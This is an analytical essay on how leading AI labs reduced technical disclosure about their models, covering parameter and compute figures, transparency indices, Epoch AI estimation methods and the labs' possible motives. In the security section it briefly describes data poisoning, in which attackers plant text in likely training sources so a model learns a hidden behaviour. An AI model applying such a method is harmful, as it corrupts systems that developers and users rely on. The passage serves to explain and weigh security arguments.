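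The PaLM paper also gave the proportions of the training data: 50% social media conversations, 27% filtered web pages, 13% books, 5% computer code, 4% Wikipedia and 1% news. Slator's *Google Pathways Language Model*, written for people in the translation industry, could present the disclosure as a recipe with a list of ingredients. According to Synced's *Google Trains a 540B Parameter Language Model With Pathways, Achieving ‘Breakthrough Performance’* (2022), the model read 780 billion tokens. The usual formula then gives its training compute:

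6 × (540 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about eight times as much as GPT-3 used. The next table compares PaLM with three later models.

| Item | PaLM (April 2022) | PaLM 2 (May 2023) | Gemini 1.0 (December 2023) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 540 billion | No | Only for the two smallest models: 1.8 and 3.25 billion | No |
| Tokens | 780 billion | No | No | No |
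| Data mix | Six sources with shares | Types of source, without shares | Types of source, without shares | Types of source, without shares |
| Hardware | 6,144 TPU v4 chips | TPU v4, no number | TPU v4 and v5e, no total | TPUs, no version or number |
| Training compute | Yes | No; "more" than PaLM | No | No |

Most of the change had happened by May 2023, two months after GPT-4 and three months after Dean's reported instruction. Google's PaLM 2 report said it was withholding details of the model's size and architecture, and gave only comparisons. The largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM but used more training compute (Synced, 2023).

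Google did explain the idea behind this. Its Google AI website describes "compute-optimal scaling", which means increasing model size and dataset size in proportion to each other. The PaLM 2 report supports the rule with experiments on small models, trained with four compute budgets between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP. Google thus publicly confirmed DeepMind's Chinchilla result, but did not show how it had applied the rule at full scale.

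The missing numbers came out within days, when CNBC reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as PaLM. Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* repeats the token figure. With these numbers, the formula gives about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.9 times PaLM's compute. This is consistent with Google's public statements that the model was smaller and took more compute. The numbers also show that Google used much more data relative to model size, with about 10.6 tokens per parameter, up from 1.4.

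### What the first Gemini report contains

*Gemini* (Gemini Team, Google, 2023) describes transformer models in three sizes: Ultra, Pro and Nano. They accept text, images, audio and video, and can take in about 32,000 tokens at once. The report gives parameter counts only for the two versions of Nano, which Google distilled from larger Gemini models to run on phones and similar devices. Owners of such devices need to know whether a model will fit into memory.

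For the largest models, the team chose the number of tokens by following the Chinchilla approach. A common reading of that approach is about 20 tokens per parameter. If a model has *N* parameters, it reads 20*N* tokens, and its training compute is

6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*²

Under this assumption, anyone who learned the model's size, token count or compute could estimate the other two. Google disclosed none of the three, and the report's model card lists the compute requirements as "not reported".

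The report is much more informative about keeping a huge training run going. Google trained Ultra in several data centres on TPU v4 chips, organised in groups of 4,096. With so many chips, some are always failing. The usual remedy is to save the model's state to storage at intervals and, after a failure, restart from the last saved copy, losing the work done since that save. The Gemini team instead kept spare copies of the state in the memory of running machines and recovered from those. The share of time the largest job spent on useful new work rose from 85% to 97%, so the same machines did about 14% more training in the same period.

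Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong results. Google's team expected such errors to affect training every week or two. It made the whole training run exactly repeatable, so that engineers could replay a calculation and find the machine that produced a different result. Only a few companies train at a scale where this matters, so Google was giving useful advice mainly to its direct competitors, though much of the advice depended on Google's own chips and software.

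*Gemini* lists web documents, books, code, images, audio and video as training data. It does not give their proportions, but reports that Google set them by experimenting with smaller models and gave more weight to specialised material towards the end of training.

One of the Gemini team's experiments shows why readers might want details of the training data. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. The team trained Gemini Ultra for another hundred steps on web extracts, left out of pretraining, that corresponded to the test's training set. Ultra's score rose to 96.0%, above the 92.3% the team measured for GPT-4. The team concluded that the choice of pretraining data can strongly affect such results, and reported a score without the extra training. That was candid, but without the data mix, outsiders cannot judge how far Gemini's other scores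 depend on similar choices.

Google still publishes some technical details about its models. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, it disclosed that it trained the models on several groups of 8,960 TPU v5p chips and that they are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The shorter model card for Gemini 3 Pro identifies it as a mixture-of-experts model too, but doesn't give the number of total or active parameters and lists the hardware only as TPUs.

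### What Google still publishes

Google is far more open about Gemma, its family of open-weight models released since February 2024. The Gemma 3 report of March 2025 gives the sizes of four models and the number of training tokens for each. Google trained the largest, which has 27 billion parameters, on 14 trillion tokens using 6,144 TPU v5p chips. Its training compute was therefore about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as PaLM's. The report also explains how Google saved memory by limiting attention in most layers to nearby tokens.

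Google was thus still willing to publish the main figures for a training run as large as PaLM's, provided that the model was no longer among its best. But it left out the data proportions, and it did not name the larger model from which it distilled Gemma 3, so someone who copied the published settings would still lack that teacher model.

Google researchers have also continued to publish new ideas for language models. In April 2024, for example, a DeepMind team described Mixture-of-Depths, a method that lets a transformer skip some calculations for less demanding tokens. Neither Dean's instruction nor the later review can have stopped all such publication, but the published papers don't show how many others Google held back, or for how long.

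The reported embargo concerned generative AI, but some people expected it to affect science too. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that develops AI for scientific research. She said in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and more than two million researchers have used its second version, according to Sherwood News.

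DeepMind had already become more guarded with AlphaFold a year before the Financial Times article. In 2021 it released the code for AlphaFold 2 with a detailed paper, but when it published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, it withheld the code and offered a website with a daily limit on predictions. Scientists protested in an open letter, and six months later DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company, uses the technology to develop drugs. Commercial value seems to explain the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 better than any distinction between language models and scientific research.

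Google DeepMind has kept releasing scientific work since then. In September 2026 it announced AlphaGenome Atlas, which predicts the effects of every possible single-letter change in human DNA, and WeatherNext 3, a new weather model.

### The leadership change of August 2026

In early August 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become the lab's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over and now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Dean left Google after 27 years to start a company, Discovery Loop. He told the New York Times that leaving would give him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, even ones that did not serve purely financial interests, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

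In their messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis discuss models, products and scientific research but do not mention the rules on publishing. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, which does not settle who decides whether a paper can be published. When Nolan wrote about the subject again later that month, she described the rules reported in 2025 but mentioned no later changes. Zeki Data, which tracks the movement of AI specialists, suggested to her that the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers.

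Another dispute, over what employees may say about the company, became public in November 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration in DeepMind's London office over legally binding limits on speech. Some contracts forbid criticism for life. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it does not apply this restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, but researchers want it to amend the old agreements too. The clauses do not govern scientific papers, but they may be one reason so many of the people who described DeepMind's publication rules would not give their names.

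## How large is the retreat?

The evidence on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google comes mainly from their own documents and what employees told reporters. Several research groups have tried to measure disclosure more systematically by scoring companies against a checklist, comparing successive versions of the same model, counting scientific papers, and recording which facts about each model are public.

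### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index three times since October 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, such as a language model or an image generator. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about a company and its flagship model, and give one point for each yes. In the first two editions, 32 indicators covered the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing, 33 covered the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 35 covered its distribution and use.

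| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
| Who compiled the evidence | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The average transparency score fell almost to its 2023 level in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral's score fell 37 points in a year, Meta's 29, OpenAI's 14, Google's 6, Anthropic's 5 and Amazon's 2. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. The December 2025 edition was still the latest a year later.

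The averages probably exaggerate both the rise and the fall. In 2023 the researchers scored what companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked the companies to write reports for the index, and gave credit for facts that first appeared there. Companies revealed something new on 16.6 indicators on average, which could account for most of the 21-point rise. Some of this was valuable, such as the first figures for a model's training compute, but some was easy to disclose, as when several companies explained that they had not used human labour to create training data.

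The researchers then rewrote the indicators for 2025, making several stricter. For example, a company now had to name its five largest sources for each way of acquiring data, and a single indicator on data sources became separate ones on languages and subject areas. A company that published the same information as in 2024 could therefore have lost points. Stanford University (2025) gave the same caveat when it announced the results.

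The set of companies also changed. Five of those scored in 2024 were missing in 2025, and the researchers added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which got 32, 26, 14 and 14 points. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the drop from 58.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped, and the index's researchers compiled the evidence on them instead. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher, so Anthropic's five-point loss may reflect less effort on the index rather than less openness elsewhere. A missing report can't explain the larger losses at Meta and OpenAI, which both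 submitted one in 2025.

The clearest losses are facts that a company once disclosed and then stopped disclosing. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed its flagship model's training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these. It still ranked third of the 13 companies, with 66 points, up from 25 in 2023.

A company's total also depends on many things that have little to do with whether a rival could copy its model. Only about ten of the 2025 indicators correspond to the nine items in a full account of a model, and none is devoted to hyperparameters. Others concern the pay of data workers, whistleblower protection or the number of people who use a product. Anthropic has never published the architecture of a Claude model, yet it outscores OpenAI. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic gives sufficient information on some indicators where OpenAI does not,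 and that the reverse is true of only two, rewards for people who report flaws and the rules on keeping users' data.

Six of the 13 companies, including OpenAI and Google, got no points for information about the model itself. The most basic indicator in this category requires the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture, so a company that leaves out only the size gets the same zero as one that discloses nothing. Training data and training compute were among the least disclosed topics across all the companies.

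IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, so high scores are still possible under the revised standard. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one.

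### Successive open models

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) avoids the problem of changing indicators by applying the same 24 pretraining indicators, taken from the index's 2025 edition, to 41 models or groups of related models from 17 families. The audit covers only models whose weights anyone can download, so it provides no evidence on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Developers released little beyond the weights for 27 of the 41. For the other 14, they also released training code and either the data or enough information to reproduce the work.

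Ten of the families had more than one release in the sample, which allowed 24 comparisons between a release and the one before it. The score fell in 11 of them, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Across all 24, developers lost credit for an indicator 38 times and gained it 28 times.

This is only weak evidence of a general decline. If rises and falls were equally likely, 11 or more of the 17 changes would be falls about one time in six. The net loss of ten points over 24 comparisons averages less than half a point per release, on a 24-point scale. The Falcon models from Abu Dhabi lost six points in a single step, from 10 to 4. The scores for Google's Gemma barely moved, at 5, 5 and 4, while those for Microsoft's Phi rose from 5 to 9 and then fell to 7 and 3. DeepSeek and Meta's Llama both ended lower than they began.

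Islam and Zaman also show that a model's total score can stay the same while the disclosures behind it change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, both scored 17. The newer release gained credit for disclosing its web crawling, mix of subjects and hardware, but lost credit for training compute, the compute provider and the models it was derived from.

A developer could lose a point without withdrawing anything, because Islam and Zaman carried a fact forward from older documents only if the newer ones stated that it still applied. They used ChatGPT for a first round of coding, then both checked every score. The second author worked from the first author's records, so they give no measure of how often two independent readers would agree. They also chose the sample themselves rather than listing every open model.

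Scores differ much more between kinds of models than over time. Models released with little more than their weights averaged 5.2 points out of 24, and none scored above 10. The more fully open models all scored between 14 and 18. Part of that gap results from the scoring method, because access to code and data determined a model's group and also earned it points.

Developers in both groups disclosed some details far more often than others. All 41 entries explained the stages of pretraining, and 37 gave the amount of data. Only two disclosed training compute in enough detail to earn the point, although some others gave chip-hours. No developer measured overlap with its training data for every test it reported, a problem that OpenAI had discussed openly for GPT-3. Among the 27 models with little beyond open weights, one developer identified its public datasets to the required standard, and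 none gave the mix of subjects or released the training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for in an open-source AI system.

### Scientific papers

John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science is done, counted papers instead. In 2015 he had been the first to point out publicly how little peer-reviewed research the blood-testing company Theranos had published, and he wondered whether AI start-ups were similar. His team looked at all 317 AI companies that were private and worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. In July 2026 the team posted the results on bioRxiv, a site for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed.

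According to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a report in the newspaper China Science Daily, the team searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a researcher from one of the AI startups as first or corresponding author. The search found 2,077 publications, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed. More than half of the startups had no publications. Together, the startups produced about 0.1% of all AI papers published in 2025.

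Citations were even more concentrated. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of them, and OpenAI alone received almost 40%. Yet few OpenAI employees published regularly. Only eight of about 4,500 had five or more qualifying papers.

These numbers are weak evidence about frontier labs as a group. Ioannidis's team included only private companies, which left out Google and Meta, although both have published far more AI research than any start-up. Most of the 317 firms never trained a frontier model, so they had no frontier training methods to disclose. The totals also combine almost three decades, so they show that the firms published little, but not that they published less over time.

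The team also did not track blog posts or technical reports, which have become the usual way to present a new model. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face said that whether results appear in a journal or on a blog matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check and extend the work. By that standard, a paper count can overstate the openness of a company that publishes many papers on side projects but keeps its main model secret, and understate that of a company that releases a well-documented model without writing a conventional paper.

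### Missing numbers in Epoch AI's data

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, keeps a public database of notable models, which it selects by hand for reasons such as record performance or many citations. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses this database, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code, and four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size.

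That comparison usefully starts before GPT-4. But OpenAI had already withheld GPT-3's training code in 2020, so the later figures do not reflect a new policy at OpenAI. Industry's share of notable models has also grown to more than 90%, and the database now includes very few from universities. Some of the shift therefore reflects a change in who builds notable models, rather than a change in what established developers disclose. The totals are also uncertain, because the report counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, while Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the web version of the same chapter, counts 59 and 35.

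Missing figures can distort the trends researchers draw from such data. According to Stanford HAI, the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the frontier labs have stopped reporting theirs. A graph of published sizes would look flat even if the largest models had kept growing. Comparisons of American and Chinese training compute are also less reliable because recent American figures are mostly estimates.

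When a developer gives no figure for compute, Epoch AI prefers to work it out from the number of parameters and tokens. If those are missing too, it turns to the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves, typically 30% to 50% for large runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of an image model that OpenAI said in 2020 had taken roughly 2,500 days to train, measured as time on a single V100 chip. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

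For many recent closed models, the only information available is how well they perform. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of these models from their benchmark scores. For each of several benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known, and finds the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. Its estimate is the median of these results.

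To check this method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of some models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the true figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 times the real amount. The method overestimates compute when a developer gets good results from little of it.

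Such estimates assume that the hidden model turned compute into performance about as efficiently as the known ones, so they cannot be used to tell whether the lab had found a better method. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores.

Its error margins for undisclosed figures are wide. The documentation cites GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, since the hardware and training time come from second-hand reports. The 90% interval for speculative estimates extends by a factor of 31 in each direction. Around the central estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the range would be 7 × 10²³, about twice GPT-3's compute, to 6.5 × 10²⁶. OpenAI had published GPT-3's training compute to three digits.

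In about mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and graded each estimate. Here GPT-4 gets the somewhat better grade of "low-precision". Counting the grades by developer gives this result:

| Developer | Models | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Google | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
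| All others | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 33 models, only Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection, had a compute figure that Epoch AI could take directly from the developer. Epoch AI gave no figure for eight models, all from OpenAI or Google, but included them because they performed well and their makers had enough chips. It could not tell whether another 22 models had passed the threshold because their compute was too uncertain.

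The grades also got worse over time. Among the 19 models from the three frontier labs, speculative grades went to none of the three from 2023, three of the seven from 2024, and seven of the nine from the first half of 2025 (counting o3 by its full release that April). The labs had already published very little about compute in 2023, so they were not necessarily disclosing less each year. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 gain much of their performance from the extra computing they do while answering, so outsiders can no longer use their scores to estimate how much computing went into training. Outsiders therefore know less than they did in 2023, even if a lab discloses as much as it did then.

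### Where the measurements agree

The two checklists and Epoch AI's data all show major gaps in what developers disclose about training data and compute, including for models with open weights. Developers are more willing to publish test results, but Wan and colleagues found that these are often hard to check because companies leave out details of the method or the overlap between the test and the training data.

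The measurements are much less consistent on the trend. The index recorded large losses at Meta and OpenAI and small ones at Google and Anthropic, but an unknown part of these losses comes from revisions to its indicators. The audit of open models found slightly more losses than gains.

The index could not have captured the main change at the frontier labs. Its first edition came out in October 2023, seven months after the GPT-4 report and five months after the PaLM 2 report. By then OpenAI and Google had already stopped disclosing how they built their best models, so the 2023 average of 37 doesn't show how much the labs disclosed before the change. Comparing the old reports with the new ones, item by item, is a better way to judge how much the leading labs stopped disclosing.

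## Why did the labs stop publishing details?

The GPT-4 report gave competition and safety as reasons for saying so little. Google has since added security, and outsiders suspect a fear of copyright suits. Any of these would give a company some reason to publish less, so the companies' statements can't settle which mattered. But the four motives are reasons to hide different things. Knowing a model's parameter count would not help anyone write a fraudulent email, so safety is a weak reason to hide it. A lab worried about copyright suits would want to hide which books it copied, but would have little reason to hide its learning rate. One can therefore work out what a lab with only one of these motives would publish, and compare that with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published.

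### Competition

ChatGPT turned language models into a mass-market product, so a lead over other labs now brought in customers as well as prestige. OpenAI withheld technical details from its GPT-4 report less than four months after releasing ChatGPT, and Google withheld the same kinds of detail about PaLM 2 two months later. Labs had worried about misuse since at least GPT-2 in 2019, but they had responded by restricting access to their models while still explaining how they had built them.

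The reports published since 2023 are quite close to what a lab would publish if it cared only about competition. Such a lab would hide whatever could save a rival time or money. It would still publish good test scores, which attract customers, and anything customers need to use the model.

A competitor who could read a model's hyperparameters (its training settings) in a paper would skip some of the search for them, which can be expensive. IBM told Wan and colleagues, for the 2025 transparency index, that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million. It spent $2 million on searching for hyperparameters, as much as it spent on the final pretraining run or on post-training, and $4 million on processing data. The proportions may be very different for a frontier model.

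Google gave the index an unusually specific reason for withholding its compute figures. It endorsed the Frontier Model Forum's method for counting FLOP but would not publish the results, because together with parameter counts they "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". The usual formula for training compute supports this. Suppose a lab disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model with 500 billion active parameters:

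tokens ≈ (6 × 10²⁵) / (6 × 500 × 10⁹) = 20 trillion

A rival would then know that the lab had used 40 tokens per parameter, and could copy that balance between model size and data without running its own experiments. But the figures would help it much less than a full description of the training method, because it would still not know which texts the lab had used or how it had set the learning rate.

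In June 2025, a group of academics advising California's governor found "systemic opacity in key areas" and listed more competition among the benefits of transparency (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). Google agrees that disclosure helps competitors but considers that a drawback.

IBM, an apparent counterexample, earned all 34 of the index's points for disclosing the resources behind its model. Wan and colleagues conclude from such cases that openness depends largely on a company's own choices. But IBM has commercial reasons to disclose, and its small model has no lead at the frontier to protect. Its business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products, so they may ask where its data came from. IBM also advertises its models partly by pointing out that some others learned from pirated data.

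Secrecy also hurts labs commercially, because publishing helps them recruit. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the most talented young researchers cared most about being able to publish. If competition explains the change, the labs must have come to value a lead over their rivals more than this hiring advantage by early 2023. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

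### Safety

A lab might fear that someone will use its published methods to do harm, or that publication will speed up AI development before anyone knows how to make advanced systems safe. These fears lead to different policies.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) consider misuse and ask whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. Publication makes little difference to attackers who could have made the discovery themselves or who couldn't apply it. It matters most to those in between, in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Who falls into that zone depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight helps highly skilled teams that could not quite have reached it alone, code helps less skilled users, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

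Only a company or government with thousands of chips could use published training details to build a model like GPT-4, but far more people could run a copy of its weights. A lab that feared only misuse would therefore guard the weights and monitor how customers used the model, which is roughly what OpenAI did with GPT-3. It would have little reason to hide a parameter count, but it might still hide its training methods, because a less careful company could use them to build a similar model and release the weights. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that even a paper without code often prompts further work that makes the research easier to apply.

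OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights but withheld the hyperparameters, which is hard to explain if its main motive was to prevent misuse. The company may well have judged these models too weak to be dangerous, but then publishing details such as the learning rate would not have been dangerous either.

Bostrom's paper is mainly about the other fear, that openness makes the race to build advanced AI closer. If every lab knows the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose a very advanced system takes another six months to make safe after it is built. A lab with a long lead can do that work, but one with a short lead would have to let others overtake it, and among many close rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards. The same problem arises if safety makes a system less effective, for example by making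 it run a hundred times slower.

Bostrom also argued that openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and that outsiders may notice dangers that developers miss, since developers get clear feedback on how capable a system is but can more easily deceive themselves about its safety. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described disagreement about openness among AI safety researchers, many of whom feared concentrating so much power in a few hands. Bostrom tentatively concluded that openness about science and code could add to the danger when advanced AI was near but would do less harm early on, so a project might start open and become closed later. But nobody could then rely on its early openness as a promise to share the benefits.

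OpenAI followed that course, which Sutskever had outlined privately in 2016. But in March 2023, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he said the GPT-4 report left out details more because of competition than because of safety, the concern behind Bostrom's argument.

A lab that wanted only to slow the race would hide the methods that make models more capable but publish its safety work, which Bostrom thought was clearly worth sharing. Two of the three labs fit this pattern in the transparency index. OpenAI and Anthropic each got 60% of the points for disclosing risks and 80% for describing safeguards, but none for training compute or the properties of their data. Google got 20% for risks and 40% for safeguards. However, a company interested only in profit might do the same as OpenAI and Anthropic, because safety results are less useful to rivals than training methods.

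### Copyright

Fear of copyright lawsuits may explain much of the labs' secrecy about data, but it can't explain most of what they stopped publishing. A lab worried only about lawsuits would hide where its data came from, but it could safely publish the number of layers, the learning rate, the number of chips and the training compute, because none of these identifies a copied work.

The way a developer obtains its training data can expose it to large legal costs. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors accused the company of downloading pirated copies of their books. The judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books without permission could be lawful, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues cite the case among the changes in how developers obtain data.

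The settlement came too late to have influenced the GPT-4 report, but the legal risk already existed. Programmers had sued OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub in November 2022 over the use of their code. OpenAI had been vague about books even earlier, when its GPT-3 paper barely identified two book collections. Competition explains this vagueness poorly, since the same paper gave rivals far more useful information. Legal caution is a better guess, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. A lab would be unlikely to give copyright as its reason, because claimants could quote the admission in court.

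Wan and colleagues also think that litigation discourages openness about data. The 13 companies in the index disclosed less about the properties of their training data than about any other topic, earning 15% of the available points. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one point out of five, for disclosing the size of their datasets. This is consistent with developers worrying more about courts than about rivals, because a token count is useful to competitors but an author cannot use it to find out whether a company copied her book.

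This explanation fits licensed data less well, because a developer that has paid for material has less to fear from naming it. Yet of all the companies in the index, only IBM disclosed its licensed sources, even though the press has reported many licensing deals. Some contracts may require confidentiality, and naming the publishers who were paid might prompt others to ask why they were not. Where neither reason applies, competition is the simpler explanation, because a rival could try to buy the same material.

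Legal caution doesn't always stop the labs from publishing. OpenAI and Anthropic report their models' dangers even though, as Wan and colleagues observe, such reports may help customers who later sue over harm.

### Security, and the argument about obscurity

Google also told the index that details of its training data could help someone poison that data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants text where a developer is likely to collect it, hoping the model will learn a hidden behaviour. Google added that attackers might combine figures on compute and model size with other facts to reverse-engineer its approach and find weaknesses.

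The point about poisoning has some force, because an attacker who knew that a lab gave extra weight to a small website would know where to plant text. But the attack would only work on a later model that used the same site, and attackers could easily guess some popular sources, such as Wikipedia, without the lab disclosing them. The point about compute is weaker, because Google already releases the weights of its Gemma models, which let an attacker study a model far more closely than a FLOP count does.

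Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Google and Anthropic, disclosed enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn the point for it, even though a lab concerned only with security would guard those details most closely. Wan and colleagues believe a company can disclose this much with little or no loss of security. If so, it is hard to see why security should require silence about training compute.

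Computer security specialists have long argued against this kind of secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the system. Hall, Mundahl and Park apply the principle to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025). They concede that hiding a well-built system's design can make an attack harder, but warn against relying on it. Secrecy doesn't remove flaws, and if outsiders can't look for them, attackers may find them first. Many companies now pay researchers to report weaknesses, and the American standards agency NIST chooses encryption methods through public contests in which anyone can try to break the candidates.

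In their example, organisations used to publish records such as Netflix viewing histories after removing people's names. After researchers showed that they could still identify some of the people, organisations became more reluctant to release such data. Here, open discussion of a method led organisations to keep more data private, so the security experts' principle is not an argument for publishing everything.

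Shevlane and Dafoe had already questioned the comparison with software. A company can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet, so publishing the flaw, after a warning to the company, usually helps defenders. Other kinds of knowledge are different:

- **Locks:** in 2003 a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system.
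- **Nuclear technology:** the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.
- **Voice cloning:** criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change.

Detection offers only partial protection. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, also used it to detect such articles. When they removed the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to spot until they retrained the detector on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not consider publication's other benefits, so they were not arguing for secrecy overall.

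Hall and colleagues accept that AI differs from software in some respects. A locksmith can publish a lock's design and keep the key secret, but a model's training data, which may include private information, shapes how the model works. Publishing the measures that developers optimise can also make them easier to game, and Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel for this problem in security.

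Shevlane and Dafoe's examples concern knowledge that someone can turn into an attack, and Kerckhoffs wrote about keeping a system safe from its enemies, so neither side of this debate deals directly with a parameter count. A company that hides a training recipe from competitors is protecting a trade secret. Secrecy can serve that purpose without being unbreakable, as long as it delays rivals.

### Which motives the evidence can separate

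The table shows what a lab would probably do if it had only one motive. The entries are judgements, and a company could dispute some of them.

| Item | Competition, or slowing the field | Misuse | Copyright | Security | Usual practice for the three labs' best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Withhold | Publish | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| Detailed architecture | Withhold | Perhaps withhold | Publish | Perhaps withhold | Withhold |
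| Hyperparameters | Withhold | Perhaps withhold | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| Token count | Withhold | Publish | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| Training compute | Withhold | Publish | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| Names of data sources | Withhold | Publish | Withhold | Withhold | Mostly withhold |
| Weights | Withhold | Withhold | Either | Withhold | Withhold |

None of the concerns about misuse, copyright or security explains why labs stopped publishing parameter counts, token counts and compute figures. These concerns may have led labs to withhold other details, especially about data, where three of the columns agree.

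Google's Gemma and Gemini models allow a closer comparison, because they come from the same company, with the same lawyers and much the same worries about misuse. Google voluntarily published the number of tokens and chips used to train Gemma 3, but withholds these figures for Gemini. We would expect this if protecting its lead determined what Google published, since Gemma 3 was not among its best models. Google kept the data proportions secret for both. Fear of lawsuits could explain that, but so could competition, if Google uses some of the same data for both.

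Competition and a wish to slow the field are much harder to tell apart, since both are reasons to hide whatever makes models better. Anthropic has given both reasons and may have meant both. It has said it does not want to speed up AI progress, and it explained its silence on 27 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index by citing a need "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google's reported six-month embargo on important papers looks more like competition, because a company that wanted to slow everyone down would have little reason to stop at six months.

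The best evidence that safety sometimes outweighs competition is what labs have recently disclosed. OpenAI published its loss figures and Anthropic its compute ceiling for the sake of safety, while acknowledging that this hurt their competitive position. The sacrifice was limited, since neither company explained how to reproduce its results, but a lab that cared only about its lead would have had little reason to make it. A proper test of Bostrom's argument would require knowing whether labs use the time they gain for safety work, and their technical reports don't include that information.

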